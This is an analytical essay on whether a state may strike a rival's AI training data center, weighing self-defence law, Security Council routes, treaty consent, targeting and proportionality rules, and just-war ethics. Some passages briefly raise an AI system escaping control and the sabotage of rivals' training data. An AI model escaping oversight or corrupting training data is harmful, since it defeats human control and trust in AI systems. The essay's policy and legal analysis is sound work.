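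When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, most international lawyers thought the attack unlawful, but many Western governments criticised it only mildly or supported it. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) interprets the governments' response as a return of the idea that a war can be "illegal but legitimate", which many governments applied to NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999. Schmitt had found a justification arguable in 2025 but saw no similar one for the 2026 attack. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the attack and describes the academic consensus as an echo chamber. The episode suggests that the diplomatic damage to Arland from an unlawful strike would depend heavily on how many governments already disliked Belmark.

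### Whether a training run is an attack

According to Völkerrechtsblog, an assessment of self-defence has to start by asking whether the act a state wants to prevent would be an armed attack. A nuclear strike plainly would be, but training a model is research and industrial production, and no state has a legal duty to remain weaker than its neighbours. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out force in self-defence. They were writing about a race for technological advantage, but the same reasoning applies to a lead large enough to frighten Arland.

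Belmark could use a finished system to carry out an armed attack, but Arland would need evidence that Belmark intended to, and the engineer has offered none.

| Test | What it requires | Arland's position |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51, read strictly | An armed attack has occurred | Fails |
| *Caroline*, read as imminence | An attack is about to happen and only force can stop it | Fails: Belmark has planned no attack that Arland knows of, and Arland has not yet tried talks |
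| Schmitt's last window | A decision to attack, the capability, and a last chance to stop it | Meets the last condition at most |
| Oakley's necessity | An attack or something tantamount to one, no practicable alternative, and competent intelligence | Weak on all three, with one unconfirmed source |
| Security Council authorisation | The Council finds a threat to the peace and considers peaceful measures inadequate | Open, since no attack need be imminent |

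The last-window test is only one of Schmitt's conditions. It appeals to ministers because Belmark would close a window by copying its weights, but that would not show what Belmark intends. Almost every large AI project passes through a stage after which bombing it would no longer work, so if Arland drops the requirement that Belmark has decided to attack, it will find a last window in almost all of them.

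The law of self-defence fits danger from a loss of control worst of all, because nobody would have decided to attack. Belmark's leaders might be as frightened as Arland's. Some states claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country whose government is unable to stop them, and Arland might extend that claim to an escaped system that was already doing serious damage. The existing claim is disputed, and extending it this way would be new. Even then, it would not justify bombing a system that was still under control.

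Arland might instead plead necessity, a separate defence that can excuse a state for breaking its obligations to save an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In the classic example, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. The case is similar in that the danger was real without anyone being an aggressor, but the *Torrey Canyon* was an abandoned wreck at sea. The UN's International Law Commission holds that necessity can't excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, including the ban on aggression.

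Sabotage without explosives is easier to defend. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting the data a rival uses to train its AI would probably not amount to a use of force. It might still be an unlawful intervention if the saboteur were trying to dictate a choice that belongs to the other state, but they see little state practice to settle when sabotage becomes intervention. Sabotage that destroys machines is much closer to force. Many lawyers say that Stuxnet was a use of force, although no government has said so. If the law is lenient about corrupting training data, Belmark could rely on that leniency to corrupt Arland's.

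### Asking the Security Council first

The Security Council can act before an attack happens. Under Article 39 it can find that something threatens the peace, and under Article 42 authorise force if it thinks sanctions and similar measures would be inadequate. A preventive strike that would be unlawful if Arland launched it alone could therefore be lawful if nine of the Council's fifteen members voted for it and no permanent member vetoed it.

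Belmark or one of its friends may have a veto on the Security Council. A permanent member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it may vote against measures that involve force. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are both permanent members, so the Council is least able to act against the most important projects. It can still help Arland by investigating a dispute that might endanger peace and by calling for provisional measures while it considers the matter, such as the halt Arland wants, with the chips idle while talks continue. A veto could block this too, but Belmark would then have to refuse a temporary pause in front of the other members.

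Time is short, and a public debate would give Belmark more reason to move its weights. A unilateral strike avoids that problem but leaves one government to judge its own evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain presented their claims about Iraq to the Security Council but failed to persuade it to authorise an invasion, and the Council's doubts about the intelligence later proved justified.

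### What a treaty could permit

A state could also consent by treaty. If Belmark had joined an agreement that allowed other members to destroy an illegal cluster on its territory, it would have accepted the risk in advance and had a say in the rules. The African Union's founding treaty similarly allows the Union to intervene in a member state in response to genocide. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take action to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece, and its troops have stayed ever since. Lawyers still disagree about whether the 1960 treaty permitted force, and about whether consent given years earlier is still valid if the government objects when the troops arrive.

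MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would explicitly mention the possibility of airstrikes, whereas similar agreements usually leave force implicit. The draft's rationale is that clear language would strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder. A related text, *Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It, sets limits on the use of force. A member would need credible evidence of a forbidden project and, except in an emergency, would first have to try steps such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. Any single member could decide to begin an action, and the treaty's council would review it, apparently afterwards.

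These limits are much stricter than any that would apply to a state striking alone. But *Article XII* also permits attacks on states that never joined and so have not consented. A treaty binds only its members, and Article 103 of the Charter gives the Charter priority over any agreement that conflicts with it. The draft tries to justify these attacks by declaring that self-defence may require preemptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly. This relies on the same contested reading of Article 51, though with more states supporting it. If nearly every government joined, their agreement might in time change customary law, but not soon enough to give Arland a legal basis for striking Belmark this month.

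### When a data center is a lawful target

If Arland bombed the site, it would start an armed conflict with Belmark, and the law of armed conflict would apply from the first bomb. This law binds the aggressor and the victim equally. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the main legal analysis of the strikes in the Gulf, a building is either a civilian object, which nobody may target, or a military objective. A military objective must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

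A data center that runs an army's targeting software or stores its intelligence would meet the first requirement, but one that holds the personnel files of park rangers would not. A contract between the owner and the armed forces is not enough, because the center itself must serve them, now or in the future. Past use does not count either. According to Just Security, a center does not become a target just because it once trained a military AI that now runs somewhere else.

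This could leave Arland without a lawful target against the danger that might give it the strongest moral reason to strike. If Belmark's army is waiting for the new system, the site's purpose may make it a military objective. But if a company is building the system for commercial customers and may lose control of it, the site may do nothing for Belmark's armed forces, however dangerous it is to the world, and it would then be a civilian object.

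Words such as "critical" or "essential" carry no legal weight in deciding whether an object is civilian, according to another Just Security analysis. Belmark can't protect a military site by calling it vital to the economy, and Arland can't turn a civilian site into a target by calling it catastrophic. The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat a building as civilian when in doubt. Iranian media said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck Amazon's data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces, but according to Just Security, an attacker has to determine that role before it attacks.

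Lawyers have not agreed on whether Iran's strikes were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. Just Security says they were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but finds too little public information to be sure. American rules generally keep the government's cloud data inside the United States, though forces in the region might have used nearby centers to run AI quickly. The Intercept (2026) also found the sites' purpose unclear, and reported legal scholars' view that a military's reliance on the cloud can make the cloud a target. Outsiders were still uncertain after weeks of study, and Arland's officers would have to judge Belmark's site before striking, from satellite pictures and one defector's account.

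### What proportionality requires

Many data centers serve hospitals, banks and an army at the same time. Under the prevailing view, military use makes the whole building a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts as a civilian loss. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single target, so they do not count it. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants attackers to count it and to spare the civilian servers where they can.

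The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". Suppose Belmark's site also hosts the records of forty hospitals. If losing those records would foreseeably kill patients, Arland would have to count the deaths, even those in another city. It would not have to count the annoyance of customers who could not reach their bank accounts. Lawyers disagree about whether a loss of service counts when nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. An attacker may also struggle to foresee these harms, because operators rarely disclose which services run in which building.

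However, Just Security notes that the advantage is small if the army keeps the same data at several sites. A copy of the weights in another city would therefore reduce both the practical value of Arland's strike and the harm it could legally cause. The advantage must also be military, and the rule was never written to measure a benefit such as the chance that a strike might save humanity. Arland's lawyers could argue that preventing a devastating attack is an enormous military advantage, but they would be stretching the word "military" very far if the fear is an accident.

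Arland would also have to choose the least harmful method that works. It could not destroy the building if it could disable the relevant servers through a cyber operation, or if the military servers could be isolated from the rest. Belmark, in turn, has a duty to keep military work away from civilian services where practicable. South Korea, for example, built a separate data center for its defence documents. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies that mix military and civilian work face growing legal risks in conflict zones.

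The legal status of the people in the building is harder to settle. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that civilian staff keep their protection unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and that dependence on private technicians makes it harder to tell who does. Tsagourias argues that civilian scientists who are indispensable to a nuclear weapons program can lose protection, whereas the Red Cross's guidance classifies scientists' work as indirect participation. An engineer who trains a general-purpose model is further from the fighting than a bomb designer. If Arland targeted the engineers, it would kill some of the people who had doubted that the project was safe.

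### Walzer's sufficient threat

Law can lag behind morality, so a minister might accept that the strike is illegal and still think it right. The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), also thought that the *Caroline* test was too strict. He would allow a state to strike first against a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent a real danger, and circumstances in which waiting greatly increases the risk. He thought that Israel met this standard in 1967, although Egypt may not have been about to attack.

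Walzer contrasted this standard with an older justification for war, that a state may attack a rival merely to keep it from growing too strong. On that view, the state loses less by fighting before the balance of power shifts. Walzer answered that power is always shifting, so states that accepted the argument would fight endless and fruitless wars. He also held that people lose their right to be left in peace only through something their state does or plainly means to do, not because their country is getting richer or better armed.

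Belmark is preparing a powerful system, and waiting might well magnify the risk, but Arland has no evidence of an intent to injure. If Arland fears domination, then under Walzer's standard it should look for that evidence and, until it finds some, arm itself and seek allies. If Arland fears a loss of control, the standard hardly fits, because an accident involves no intent. One could drop the intent requirement for dangers of this kind. Health authorities quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, and few of us object if the disease is deadly enough. But a missile kills people rather than restricting them, so the analogy supports demanding that Belmark stop much better than it supports bombing Belmark's staff.

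### Luban's rule and its exception

David Luban, a philosopher of law, asks in "Preventive War" (2004) which general rule would have the best results if states followed it. He argues that a rule permitting preventive war would make wars much more common, because ordinary rivals would qualify as threats to one another. Each would have to fear that its own weapons program gave the other a reason to attack, so each would have a new reason to attack first. Governments also judge such threats badly and in their own favour.

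He allows an exception for rogue states, which are militaristic, hold an ideology that favours violence, have a record of acting on it, and are becoming more able to do serious harm. An attack by such a state may be so likely that how soon it would come matters less, and a state it threatens is permitted to strike early. The exception is narrow because most rivals don't have all these features.

Arland probably can't use the rogue-state argument. Nothing in the case shows that Belmark has a violent ideology or a record of aggression, and a peaceful democracy with a reckless AI company would not be a rogue state. The label is also easy to abuse. The 2002 US strategy counted hatred of the United States among the marks of a rogue state, which made a government's opinion of Washington part of the case for attacking it. Luban's criteria are better because they depend more on conduct, but the threatened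 state would still apply them itself.

### When the stakets are high enough to break a rule

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will answer that a rule is worth following only because of the harm it prevents, and that obeying this one would save nobody if Belmark's system would kill everyone. Even some philosophers who judge acts by rules make an exception for disaster. Brad Hooker, for example, includes a rule that people should prevent disaster, which can override the others. Walzer too lets a community break the rules that protect civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both close and horrifying. He applied this exception to Britain's bombing of German cities while Britain stood nearly alone against the Nazis, but condemned the bombing that continued after the danger had passed.

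This reply is right that no rule about war should be absolute regardless of the consequences, but it is much weaker when the disaster is only a possibility. The minister is weighing certain deaths at the site and a chance of war against an uncertain catastrophe that the strike might not prevent. An exception that applies whenever a government *believes* the stakes are extreme would cover most preventive wars in history.

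A simple calculation illustrates how a general permission to strike first might work. Suppose that ten pairs of rival states watch each other's AI facilities and each state judges its rival's once a year, for a total of 20 judgments. If each judgment has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and governments strike on every alarm, there would be one mistaken strike a year on average. Suppose also that one truly dangerous facility appears every ten years and the rival always recognises it. The invented figures used earlier give a loss of 5 for each strike on a harmless site and a gain of 45 for a strike on a dangerous one.

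| Assumed harm | Gain from one justified strike in ten years | Loss from ten mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe 100, war 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Catastrophe 1,000, war 40 | 495 | 50 |
| Catastrophe 1,000, war 1,000 | 399 | 1,010 |

The consequentialist argument is clearly stronger in the second row. But a case belongs in that row only if the catastrophe would be far worse than any war a strike could start. Among nuclear powers, that is a large assumption unless the catastrophe is extinction. The table also leaves out how states would respond to permission to strike first. Some might give up dangerous projects, as supporters of deterrence hope. Others would hide their facilities, and more false alarms would follow.

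The 2004 UN panel objected to states deciding on their own to strike preventively because "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." If suspicion of a powerful AI were enough to justify an attack, Belmark could bomb Arland this week on the word of a frightened engineer there.

A narrower permission to strike first might survive this objection. It could require that the target had refused a halt and an inspection that the attacker had accepted for its own sites, and that several governments with no stake in the rivalry had examined the evidence and agreed. Arland would then have to present its case to governments that could reject it, and it might lose days that it believes it cannot spare.
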